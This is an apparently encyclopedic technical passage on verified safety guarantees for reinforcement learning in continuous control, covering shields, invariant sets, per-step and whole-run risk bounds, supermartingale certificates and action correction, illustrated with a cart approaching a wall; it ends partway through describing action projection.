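# Verified safety guarantees for reinforcement learning in continuous control, and their limits

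## Learned controllers, action checks and the kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. In continuous control, the actions are real-valued quantities, such as torques or accelerations, that a controller must choose many times a second. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train four-legged robots to walk and drones to race. A controller trained this way can perform very well and still occasionally cause a collision, because nothing in ordinary training rules that out. Researchers working on verified safety guarantees try to rule out such failures, or at least quantify the risk, using mathematical proof or statistics with stated assumptions.

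### Training by trial and error

The state is the set of quantities, such as position and speed, that describe the machine and its surroundings at one moment. An action is the command that the controller sends next. The reward is the number that a scoring rule, written by the designers, assigns to each step. The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns the observed state into an action. A run, or episode, is one stretch of operation from a starting state to a stop. Many algorithms for continuous control train two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given state and action. Training adjusts the actor so that actions the critic rates highly become more likely. Chance affects the initial network weights and the exploratory actions, and the random seed is the number that fixes these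 random choices.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on joining machine learning with control theory, write the goal of training as the policy that maximises

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₖ is the reward at step k, γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the expected value, the average over all possible runs.

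Rare accidents barely change that average. Suppose a warehouse cart either earns 1 point for making a delivery or loses 10 for hitting a wall on each run. A policy that never hits the wall averages 1 point a run, while one that hits it once in a thousand runs averages 0.989. If the scoring rule also rewards speed, a slightly faster and more reckless policy can score higher. Designers can raise the penalty, but training then has to estimate the effect of an event that occurs only a handful of times, and the result still describes only an average. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the machine's dynamics, as "none intrinsic".

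A high final reward does not show that a learner was safe during training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment in which a simulated delivery drone was trained on a grid it shared with a second drone, with and without a checker that blocked every action from which a collision could become unavoidable. Over five repetitions, the unprotected learner eventually avoided collisions and earned about as much reward as the protected one, but it accumulated safety violations during training, while the protected learner had none. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) adds that a hand-written reward can overlook a detail which the policy then exploits, and that even a correct reward does not guarantee safe behaviour in states unlike those seen in training.

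### A cart and a wall

As an example, suppose a cart rolls along a straight track toward a wall. Its state is its distance to the wall and its speed. Ten times a second, the policy outputs an acceleration between −2 and +2 metres per second squared, where positive values speed the cart up toward the wall. The safety specification is that the cart never hits the wall.

The safe set is the set of states that meet the specification, here every state in which the cart is still short of the wall. A system in the safe set may still be about to leave it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not yet hit the wall, so its state is in the safe set, but stopping in time would take a deceleration of more than 160 times gravity.

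The more useful notion is an invariant set, a set of safe states from which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works it out for this very example. A cart that moves at speed v and brakes at its maximum rate b stops after v/b seconds and covers a distance of v²/(2b) on the way. The largest invariant set therefore contains the approaching states whose distance to the wall is at least v²/(2b). With b = 2, the cart needs one metre at 2 metres per second and four metres at 4. Full braking keeps it inside the set, since the distance left and the distance needed shrink by equal amounts. (Derajić, like Hobbs and colleagues, reserves the name "safe set" for this smaller set and calls the larger one the constraint set.)

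A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed action, policy or policy change. For the cart, it can be a single inequality requiring that the braking distance after the action be no more than the distance to the wall. Suppose the cart is 1.2 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second. Coasting for a tenth of a second leaves it 1.0 metre away, which is exactly its braking distance, so the verifier accepts. Full acceleration for the same time leaves it 0.99 metres away at 2.2 metres per second, and it would then need 1.21 metres to stop. The verifier rejects this action, although the collision is still more than half a second away.

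Sensors and brakes are imprecise, so a verifier must consider every state the cart might end up in. The reachable set is the set of states a system can get to within a given time. For most machines nobody can compute it exactly, so the software computes an enclosure, a usually larger set that contains it. If the position reading can be off by 5 centimetres either way, coasting may leave the cart anywhere between 0.95 and 1.05 metres from the wall. Part of that range lies outside the invariant set, so the verifier now rejects coasting and accepts only braking at about 0.5 metres per second squared or harder.

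If the cart was in fact exactly 1.2 metres away, the verifier has rejected a safe action, which is a false rejection. The dangerous mistake is a false acceptance, in which the verifier accepts an unsafe action. If the verifier assumes a brake strength of 4 but the real strength is 2, it accepts full acceleration in the example, and the cart hits the wall at nearly 1 metre per second with its brakes fully on. The false-acceptance rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a proposal, given that the proposal is unsafe.

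A verifier is sound if it never accepts anything unsafe, provided its assumptions hold. Those assumptions matter because every such proof is about a model of the machine. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, so soundness alone does not make a verifier useful. Krasowski and colleagues define the actions that a sound check can verify as a subset of the actions that are really safe, and the practical aim is to make that subset large. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) separates verification from falsification, a form of testing that searches for a case in which the system breaks its specification. Failing to find such a case does not prove that the system meets its specification.

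A safety filter, or shield, puts a verifier between the policy and the machine and replaces or corrects the actions that the verifier rejects. The replacement often comes from a backup controller, which is simple and which engineers trust to be safe. For the cart, full braking is enough. Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no information about the pilot. A filter can likewise work without information about the neural network it checks, which is much of its appeal.

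### What is checked, for how long, and how surely

Safety guarantees that sound alike in a paper's abstract can differ greatly in what the verifier checks, how long the result holds, and how certain it is.

A check can apply to an action, a policy or an update. An action check runs during operation, before each command reaches the machine, so it has to finish within the control period, which is a tenth of a second for the cart. But as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the main controller. A policy check examines the whole network before the machine starts operating. It can take hours, but its result applies only to that network, and further training invalidates it. An update check runs during learning and examines each change to the policy before it takes effect.

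*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the field by time horizon into step-wise and multi-step verification. Step-wise verification determines whether any input in a given region, such as all sensor readings within a given error of one state, produces a forbidden output. It needs no model of how the machine moves. Multi-step verification follows the policy and the machine together and determines whether any run from a given set of starting states can reach an unsafe state. Step-wise tools are more mature, and the survey's overview table lists only three multi-step methods.

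A proof about each individual step can be correct and still not prevent a crash. For example, a proof might show that the cart's network never accelerates when the wall is less than a metre away. But at 3 metres per second the cart needs 2.25 metres to stop, so if it gets that close at that speed, it will hit the wall anyway. Checking a few steps ahead may not help either. At 0.99 metres from the wall and 2.2 metres per second, the cart can't reach the wall in the next three steps whatever it does, so a three-step check for contact would let it pass even though it can no longer stop in time. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) states that a filter that falls back on braking must look ahead for longer than the stopping time under maximum braking, which is 1.1 seconds for the cart at 2.2 metres per second. A cart that has stopped short of the wall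 can stay there, so a verified plan that ends at a standstill keeps it safe indefinitely.

With an invariant set, looking one step ahead can be enough for a guarantee without a time limit. If the run starts inside the set and the verifier accepts only actions that lead back into it, then by induction an acceptable action exists at every later step. Krasowski and colleagues base their formal account on this argument. It does not carry over to probabilities, because a small risk at every step becomes a near certainty given enough steps. Könighofer and colleagues therefore use a finite horizon for probabilistic shields, such as the mission time or the expected life of the battery.

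Krasowski and colleagues sort safety methods by degree of certainty into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. Soft constraints bring safety into the training objective, through the reward or an added cost. They require no model and usually make the policy safer, but they don't guarantee that any particular run will be safe. A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of a violation. A hard guarantee rules out violations for every disturbance within the assumed limits, and Krasowski and colleagues call a method "provably safe" only if it does this during training as well as afterwards.

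Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) had already written three such levels as formulas in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. Let cₖ be a number that is positive when the machine breaks the rule at step k.

- Hard: cₖ ≤ 0 at every step.
- Probabilistic: Pr(cₖ ≤ 0) ≥ p at every step, for some stated p below 1.
- Soft: cₖ ≤ ε, where ε may be greater than zero and the objective charges a penalty for it.

The probabilistic formula applies to each step separately, so the chance of a violation at some point in a run can be higher than the per-step limit. Brunke and colleagues also place at the soft level a limit d on the expected total cost of a run: E[c₀ + c₁ + …] ≤ d. This constraint is less strict than it looks. If a collision costs 1 and ends the run, and nothing else has a cost, then with d = 0.01 a policy that hits the wall in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint.

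Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees are generally impossible when disturbances are unbounded, since a strong enough push can defeat any braking distance. If nobody can bound the errors, the best available guarantee is probabilistic, and its usefulness depends on how high the probability is. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at a probability of 10⁻⁹, which Hobbs and colleagues explain as one in a billion flight hours. A guarantee with p = 0.99 allows a failure probability of up to 0.01, which is far higher.

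### Why continuous actions are harder than a list

If a controller chooses among five moves, the software checks all five in each state and removes the unsafe ones. Könighofer and colleagues work in this setting. When states and actions are both finite, computing a shield with absolute guarantees takes time proportional to the size of the model, and existing methods can handle billions of states.

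The cart can choose any acceleration between −2 and +2, so the software cannot check every action individually. It has to compute the region of safe actions instead. In the example with perfect sensors, that region was the interval from −2 to 0, and one inequality was enough to find it. For a robot arm with seven joints, the region lies in seven dimensions, may have an awkward shape and changes with every state. Allowing only ten torque levels per joint would still leave ten million combinations to check.

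The usual solution is to approximate the true region with a simple shape that fits inside it. Krasowski and colleagues propose a method that restricts the policy to a box centred on the middle of the full action range, and they acknowledge that the box can be too small. For the cart, the middle of the range is 0, and the only such box inside the interval from −2 to 0 is the single action 0, so the cart may coast but not brake. With the 5-centimetre sensor error, no such box exists. A filter can avoid the problem by testing only the action that the policy proposes, which takes far less computation, but it needs a safe substitute ready whenever the test fails.

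The states are also continuous, which makes it harder to compute the invariant sets that such tests rely on. The standard solvers lay a grid over the state space, so their memory and computing time grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six state variables. The cart has two. The largest systems in Derajić's experiments have 13, and for these a neural network approximates the invariant set without the grid solver.

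## From a per-step error rate to the risk of a whole run

A verifier that sometimes makes mistakes can still be useful if the mistakes are rare. How rare they must be depends on the length of the run, since a controller that acts 50 times a second makes 180,000 decisions an hour. It also depends on what "error rate" means, because researchers use the term for at least four different probabilities.

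### Four quantities called an error rate

Suppose a policy proposes 10,000 actions, 200 of them unsafe, and the verifier accepts 2 of the unsafe actions and 9,310 of the safe ones. Three different rates describe this result:

- The false-acceptance rate, the share of unsafe proposals that the verifier accepts, is 2 in 200, or 1%.
- The unsafe share of accepted actions is the probability that an action is unsafe, given that the verifier accepted it. Here it is 2 in 9,312, or about 0.02%.
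- The per-step risk is the probability that the policy proposes an unsafe action and the verifier accepts it. Here it is 2 in 10,000, or 0.02%.

The share of accepted actions that are unsafe is close to the per-step risk only because this verifier accepts most proposals. If it accepted just 98 of the safe actions, that share would rise to 2%, but the per-step risk would still be 0.02%.

The per-step risk depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Early in training, half of all proposals might be unsafe. A verifier with the same 1% false-acceptance rate would then let through 50 unsafe actions in 10,000, 25 times as many. A per-step risk measured with a well-trained policy is therefore a poor guide to safety during training.

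The fourth quantity is the chance that calibration gives a wrong risk limit. Engineers often choose a verifier's threshold using calibration data, which are held-out runs or samples with known outcomes. By bad luck, those data may make the system look safer than it is. A typical guarantee therefore has two numbers, such as "with 95% confidence, the risk of a run is at most 1%". The remaining 5% is the chance that the 1% limit is wrong, not the fraction of runs that fail. If the limit is wrong, it is wrong for every run and every machine that uses the threshold. The chance that a newly calibrated filter fails on its first run is at most 5% plus 1%, or 6%.

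Some methods repeat a randomised calculation in every state, so this chance of being misled recurs at each step. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) consider such methods unsuitable for long runs because the statistical error accumulates.

### Compounding over a run

Let p be the per-step risk and H the number of steps. If errors at different steps are independent, a run has no unsafe accepted action with probability (1 − p)ᴴ, so

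run risk = 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ

If errors are independent and each step has a probability p = 0.001 of error, a 1,000-step run has a 63% chance of at least one error. The cart acts ten times a second, so it takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

Solving the formula for p gives the highest per-step risk that meets a target for the whole run. To keep the risk of a one-hour run at 1% with 50 steps a second, p can be at most about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. Aviation's standard of one failure in a billion flight hours would require p to be at most about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

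*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of runtime checks for software agents, splits the per-step risk into two factors: q, the probability that a proposal is unsafe, and β, the probability that the check accepts an unsafe proposal (the false-acceptance rate). The risk over a run of H steps is then 1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ. If 2% of proposals are unsafe and 1% of those pass, the risk over 1,000 steps is 18%. Treating the 1% false-acceptance rate as the per-step risk would give more than 99.99%, which is correct only if every proposal is unsafe.

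These figures count runs with at least one unsafe accepted action. Some of those runs will end without a crash because a disturbance happens to push the machine the right way. However, a check at each decision can miss a violation between decisions. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tightens the constraints at the decision times until they imply, with high probability, that the patient's state stays safe between them too.

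*Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2020) proposed a collision-avoidance method for robots with imprecise sensors and motion. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, raised the compounding problem. According to the meta-review, the reviewer was concerned that guarantees for each time step allow "high chances of failure in the long term".

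### When errors are not independent

Real errors are seldom independent. A dirty camera that causes a verifier error now will probably cause another a fiftieth of a second later. The union bound still gives an upper limit on the risk of the whole run, because it doesn't require errors to be independent.

Let N be the number of unsafe accepted actions in a run. The run has a problem if N is at least 1. Since N is a whole number and never negative, the probability that N ≥ 1 is at most the average of N. That average is the sum of the risks at the individual steps, because averages add up whether or not the events are related. Therefore

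run risk ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_H

or simply Hp if every step has the same risk.

When Hp is small, the bound is only slightly stricter than the calculation that assumes independence. For the one-hour run with a 1% target, it allows a per-step risk of 5.56 in 100 million, against 5.58 under independence. The bound becomes useless once Hp reaches 1, as it does with a per-step risk of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, because it then limits the run risk only to at most 100%.

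The bound is also loose when errors cluster. Suppose a camera is blind throughout one run in a thousand, and an unsafe action gets through at every step of that run but never in the other runs. The risk at each step and the risk of the whole run are then both 0.001. Suppose instead that exactly one unsafe action gets through in every run, at a random one of its 1,000 steps. The risk at each step is still 0.001, but every run contains an error. An average per-step risk of 0.001 is therefore compatible with any run risk from 0.1% to 100%, so the run risk can exceed the 63% given by the independence formula.

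A stronger per-step guarantee removes this uncertainty by ensuring that the risk at each step is at most p *whatever has happened before*. The probability of getting through all H steps is then a product of H factors, each at least 1 − p, so the independence formula gives an upper limit on the risk of the whole run even when errors are related. A guarantee that holds in every state has this form if each disturbance is independent of earlier ones, but an error rate averaged over test data does not.

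### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

Even over a few steps, it is hard to design a shield that keeps the total risk below a chosen threshold. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study this problem for systems with finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with given probabilities.)

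A classical shield blocks every action that adds any avoidable risk, which can leave the policy with very few options. A common alternative, which Heck and colleagues call a δ-shield, blocks an action only if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a fixed limit δ.

Their small example of the problem can be read as a robot passing three points. At each of the first two, the robot can take a shortcut that causes an accident with probability 0.1, or a risk-free detour. At the third, a risk of 0.1 is unavoidable. The total risk is 0.1 with no shortcuts, 0.19 with one, and 0.271 with both. The safety threshold is 0.2, so the robot may take one shortcut but not both.

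Each shortcut on its own raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19. A limit of 0.09 or more on the risk added per action allows both shortcuts, and the total risk then exceeds the threshold. Any lower limit blocks both, although one would have been acceptable. No fixed limit works, because the second shortcut is acceptable only if the robot did not take the first. With ten shortcuts, a shield that allowed each of them would permit a total risk of 0.69.

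So the shield has to keep a record of the run. Heck and colleagues prove that even a complete record is not enough to make a shield both safe and maximally permissive. A safe shield keeps the total risk within the threshold, whatever policy it supervises. A maximally permissive shield never blocks an action of a policy that already meets the threshold.

The proof uses a machine that enters either a left or a right corridor, each with probability one half. In either corridor, the policy can choose a careful action with no risk or a reckless one that always ends in an accident. The risk threshold is 0.5. A policy that is reckless in only one corridor, whether left or right, has a risk of exactly 0.5 and is acceptable. A policy that is reckless in both corridors always has an accident.

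Suppose the machine is in the left corridor and the policy proposes the reckless action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the acceptable policy that is reckless only on the left. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the reckless action on the right, or it would let through the policy that is reckless in both corridors. But blocking it there interferes with the acceptable policy that is reckless only on the right. No shield can therefore meet both requirements, because the total risk depends on what the policy would do in both corridors, while a run shows its choice in only one. With small changes, the argument works for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. At a threshold of exactly 0, the classical shield meets both requirements.

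### Shields that keep count

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that relax one requirement. Two of them rely on opposite assumptions about the situations a run did not reach.

The optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in situations it has not encountered. It adds up the extra risk of the choices made so far, weighting each by the probability of reaching that point, and allows a new choice if the total stays within the difference between the threshold and the lowest achievable risk. The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in those situations and allows a risky choice only after the policy has acted safely enough to offset it.

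In the shortcut example, suppose the policy takes the first shortcut with probability one half. The total risk is 0.145 if it then avoids the second shortcut and 0.2305 if it always takes it, so the optimistic shield allows the choice and the pessimistic shield blocks it. The optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it isn't safe, since it allows recklessness on both sides in the corridor example. The pessimistic shield is safe, but in the experiments it allowed almost nothing that the classical shield would have blocked.

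A saturated shield lies between these two. It is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. For the corridors, one saturated shield allows recklessness only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Such shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no direct method for computing one, so they start from the classical shield and go through a list of recorded situations and choices. They allow each choice if the worst policy then permitted still meets the threshold. The order matters because an early addition can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful one later.

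The list can come from an existing log (the offline version) or from the machine's own runs (the online version). The online version must wait until a run ends before it changes the shield. If it updated the shield during a run, the machine could act recklessly on whichever side, left or right, chance had led it to, and the total risk would be 1.

The experiments covered a corridor with slippery cells, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. Each table entry gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed. Every row uses a "greedy" policy that pursued reward and ignored safety.

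| Task and risk without a shield | Threshold | Classical | Limit per action | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 0.479 | 0.01 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79% | 0.010; 79% |
| Smaller drone task, 0.240 | 0.20 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
| Larger drone task, 0.912 | 0.05 | 0; 16% | 0; 16% | 0.050; 25% | 0.050; 26% |
| Larger drone task, 0.912 | 0.20 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |

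In the first two rows, the per-action limit blocked no actions and the risk exceeded the threshold, by a factor of almost 48 in the power-management problem. In the third row, the limit was as strict as the classical shield. In the last row, it stayed within the threshold and allowed more actions than the new shields, but its design did not guarantee this. The new shields stayed within the threshold and usually allowed more actions than the classical shield, though the gain was sometimes small, as in power management.

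Using the history also made the shield more permissive. In the smaller drone task at the 0.20 threshold, a version that ignored the history allowed only 24% of actions, compared with 66% for the offline shield. Even the slowest case handled about 700 checks a second, so computing time was not an obstacle. Most of the offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps.

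Both negative results also hold in continuous control. A gust that blows a drone left or right creates the same dilemma as the two corridors, and small risks add up whether or not the set of states is finite. The constructions are harder to transfer because they require the lowest achievable risk from every state, which software can compute for a finite model but usually only approximate for a continuous one. They also store individual histories, and a machine with real-valued states almost never repeats a history exactly.

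### Splitting a risk budget

A designer can fix an acceptable run risk R and divide it among the steps. If each of H steps gets a share of R/H, the union bound guarantees a run risk of at most R. The shares can also be unequal, with more risk allowed during a landing than in level flight. Shares of R/2, R/4, R/8 and so on never add up to more than R, however long the run lasts, but they soon become smaller than any practical verifier can achieve.

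Ray applies the limit R/H to the false-acceptance rate, which avoids any assumption about how often the policy proposes unsafe actions. This makes the verifier stricter than it needs to be, by a factor of 50 if only 2% of proposals are unsafe.

A fixed split also wastes any risk the policy does not use. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tracks the remaining budget during the run, starting from the acceptable risk for the whole run. With each action, the policy also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts only if the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, does not exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must also be at least a computed upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from there, and this bound is 1 once the violation has happened. Since the average budget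 never grows, the probability of a violation can't exceed the initial budget.

In the corridor example, a policy with a risk budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, or the reverse. It cannot assign 1 to both, because the average would be 1. The method avoids the dilemma that Heck and colleagues found by requiring the policy to set a risk level for each corridor in advance, so the shield no longer has to assume one. For finite models and under mild assumptions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield admits all safe policies and no unsafe ones.

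Their method uses samples to estimate a range for each transition probability, so it does not need the exact values. Because it guards against the worst values in the ranges, the whole guarantee holds with the confidence that the ranges contain the true probabilities. The chance that they do not is the fourth error rate from the start of this section, and it applies once, to the learned model, not at every step. In the experiments, a shield that used single estimates instead of ranges could exceed the allowed risk. For systems with infinitely many states, the shield uses a finite abstraction, a simplified model that groups many states together.

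### Calibrating on whole runs

Calibrating on whole runs instead of single steps removes the factor H. Ray proves this for conformal calibration, a family of methods that set thresholds from held-out data.

Suppose the verifier gives every proposed action a danger score and blocks those at or above a threshold. Engineers find the lowest score that any unsafe action received in each of n calibration runs, then set the threshold to the smallest of these n scores. The verifier can accept an unsafe action in a new run only if the lowest score among that run's unsafe actions is smaller than all n. If the new run is statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the smallest score, so the probability that the new run contains an unsafe accepted action is at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration runs, this probability is at most 1%.

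This argument holds regardless of the length of a run or how errors within it are related. Doing the same with individual proposals would take far more data. Engineers would need about 18 million unsafe proposals to reach the share of R/H that a one-hour run at 50 steps a second requires.

The saving depends on the stronger assumption that whole runs are interchangeable. Ninety-nine one-minute runs therefore provide no guarantee for an hour-long run. Runs recorded without the filter may not be interchangeable with filtered runs either, because replacing an action changes the machine's later states and the actions the policy then proposes. The 1% is also an average over possible sets of calibration data, so the threshold computed from any one set may carry a higher risk.

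### Certificates for unlimited time

A supermartingale certificate can bound the risk of a run that has no time limit. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, such as the wealth of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. If the gambler starts with 1 euro and cannot borrow, the chance of reaching 100 euros is at most 1 in 100, however long they play.

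To see why, let V be a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at V₀. Choose a level λ, and freeze the value at the moment it first reaches λ. The frozen process still never rises on average, so after n steps its average is at most V₀. In the runs that have reached λ, the value is at least λ, and in all the others it is at least 0. The average is therefore at least λ times the probability of having reached λ within n steps, which means that this probability is at most V₀/λ. Since n does not appear in the result, it holds for any length of time:

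Pr(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V₀/λ

This is Ville's inequality. The travelling risk budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is also a supermartingale, with the initial budget as V₀ and λ = 1.

For a controller, V is a function of the state. Suppose the cart is backing away from the wall on a slippery floor. At each step, its distance from the wall grows by a centimetre with probability 2/3 and shrinks by a centimetre with probability 1/3. Let V be (1/2)ᵐ when the cart is m centimetres from the wall. Each step halves V with probability 2/3 and doubles it with probability 1/3, so V stays the same on average. V equals 1 at the wall. If the cart starts 10 centimetres away, V₀ is 1/1024, so the chance that it *ever* touches the wall is less than 0.1%.

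This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic because the cart tends to move away, so its risk per step shrinks quickly enough for the total risk to stay small. If the risk were 0.1% at every step forever, an accident would eventually be certain, and no function could satisfy the conditions and give a useful bound.

For most machines, nobody can write such a function down by hand. Žikelić and colleagues train a neural network to represent it, together with the policy. Their certificate covers a reach-avoid task, in which the system must reach a target without first entering an unsafe region. With R as the acceptable probability of failure, the function V must meet four conditions:

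- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/R in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/R, its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount ε > 0 at each step.

By Ville's inequality, V reaches 1/R with probability at most R, which limits the risk of entering the unsafe region. The steady decrease in V leads the system to the target, because V cannot be negative and so cannot keep falling forever. A task with no target requires only safety, so ε can be zero.

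A trained network might violate these conditions somewhere, so a separate program checks them. It covers the state space with a grid and tests the expected decrease at each grid point, with an extra margin for the states in between. The margin depends on Lipschitz constants, which bound how much a function's output can change for a unit change in its input. If the check fails, the program returns the states where it failed for further training or refines the grid. If the check succeeds, the certificate is valid for the whole continuous region, however the network was trained.

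Žikelić and colleagues tried this on three simulated tasks with a time limit of three hours. The highest whole-run success probabilities they could verify were 93.3% for a two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task, which still allows failure in up to about one run in ten. A simpler method that considered safety only after finding a certificate for reaching the target gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

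When the method started from poorly trained policies and kept them fixed, certification failed on all three tasks. When it could change the policy along with the certificate, it verified 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed for the pendulum.

The main reason higher probabilities could not be verified was the shape of V, which has to rise from 1 in the starting states to 1/R in the unsafe ones. If these regions are one unit apart, a success probability of 90% requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 9, while 99.9999% requires at least 999,999. A steeper function needs a larger margin, and therefore a much finer grid.

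In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. The function then only has to rise from 0 to ln(1/R), which is about 13.8 for a success probability of 99.9999%. The condition on the expected decrease becomes somewhat harder to satisfy, but the gentler slope more than makes up for it. In a worked example at 99.99%, the grid could be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, or about 3,600 times fewer points in two dimensions. Badings and colleagues also found a way to compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks. With both changes, they consistently verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999%, or at most one failure in a million runs.

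A number like that is only as reliable as the model used in the check, which consists of a given formula for the dynamics and a given probability distribution for the disturbances. If strong gusts are slightly more common than in the model, the policy and the certificate stay the same, but the true risk can be far above one in a million.

The certificates of Žikelić, Badings and their colleagues treat time as a series of steps, so they do not cover what happens between steps. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) extends the approach to systems whose state and noise evolve continuously. If the certificate is at least β throughout the unsafe region, the probability of success is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/β, and this guarantee includes the time between decisions.

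## Correcting actions with a precomputed safe set on a pendulum and a quadrotor

If engineers can bound every disturbance, they can aim for a verified per-step risk of exactly zero, so that no risk accumulates over a run. Krasowski and colleagues built filters with this aim for a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), and compared three ways of handling an action that fails the safety check. Their benchmark, published in a journal in 2023, was the first such comparison. Research published in 2026 explained part of what they found.

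### From a safety function to a safe run

Krasowski and colleagues describe the verifier as a safety function φ of a state s and an action a:

φ(s, a) = 1 if the verifier has proved that a is safe in s, and 0 otherwise

An action with φ(s, a) = 1 is a verified action, and a safe state with at least one verified action is a verified state. The function may return 1 only if every state the machine could reach by taking the action is verified.

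The safety proof is the induction described in the first section. If a run starts in a verified state, each verified action leads to another verified state, where a further verified action exists. (If the run has a fixed length, its last state only has to be safe, because no action follows it.)

The definition is circular because verified actions and verified states depend on each other. An invariant set removes this circularity. A textbook method for computing one starts with all safe states, deletes those from which no action is sure to keep the machine among the remaining states, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. For a cart approaching a wall, the first pass deletes the states in which the cart hits the wall during the next step even under full braking. The second pass deletes the states that lead only to those, and so on, until the cart has enough room to brake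 from every remaining state.

Krasowski and colleagues used a more scalable algorithm by Lukas Schäfer, Felix Gruber and Matthias Althoff. It runs once, before training, and produces an invariant set with flat faces, along with a controller that keeps the machine inside the set. The set is a list of linear inequalities, Cs ≤ q, with one row for each face.

During operation, the software encloses all states that the machine could be in after the next step in a zonotope, a symmetrical shape with a centre c and a list of directions G. It contains every point c + Gβ for which each entry of β lies between −1 and 1. The whole zonotope lies inside the invariant set exactly when

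Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q

where 1 is a column of ones. For each face, Cc is the value at the centre, and |CG|1 is the most that the directions can add to it. Suppose one face requires position plus speed to be at most 11, in metres and metres per second. If the predicted position is 8.9 give or take 0.05 and the predicted speed is 1.8 give or take 0.1, the left side is 10.7 + 0.15 = 10.85, and the action passes for this face.

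### The cart at eight metres

The cart from the first section shows the whole procedure, this time with only two decisions a second. The wall is at 10 metres, and the cart is at 8 metres, moving towards it at 2 metres per second. It can accelerate or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. For an approaching cart at position x with speed v, the invariant set is

x + v²/4 ≤ 10

A constant acceleration a over half a second takes the cart to position 9 + a/8 and speed 2 + a/2. Putting these into the inequality gives

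10 + a(10 + a)/16 ≤ 10

Within the permitted range from −2 to +2, this holds only when a is between −2 and 0, so those are the verified actions. An acceleration of +2 would bring the cart to 9.25 metres at 3 metres per second. It would then need 2.25 metres to stop but have only 0.75, so the verifier rejects this action. Coasting brings the cart to 9 metres at 2 metres per second, with exactly the one metre it needs to stop.

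### Replacement, projection and masking

**Action replacement** executes the proposed action if it passes and a substitute ψ(s) if it does not:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, otherwise ψ(s)

The substitute action can come from a backup controller, which brakes the cart at −2, or be drawn at random from all verified actions, which for the cart lie between −2 and 0. To draw at random, the software must compute the whole region of verified actions, but with a backup controller it only has to test the proposed action.

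**Action projection** picks the verified action â closest to the proposal:

executed action = the â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

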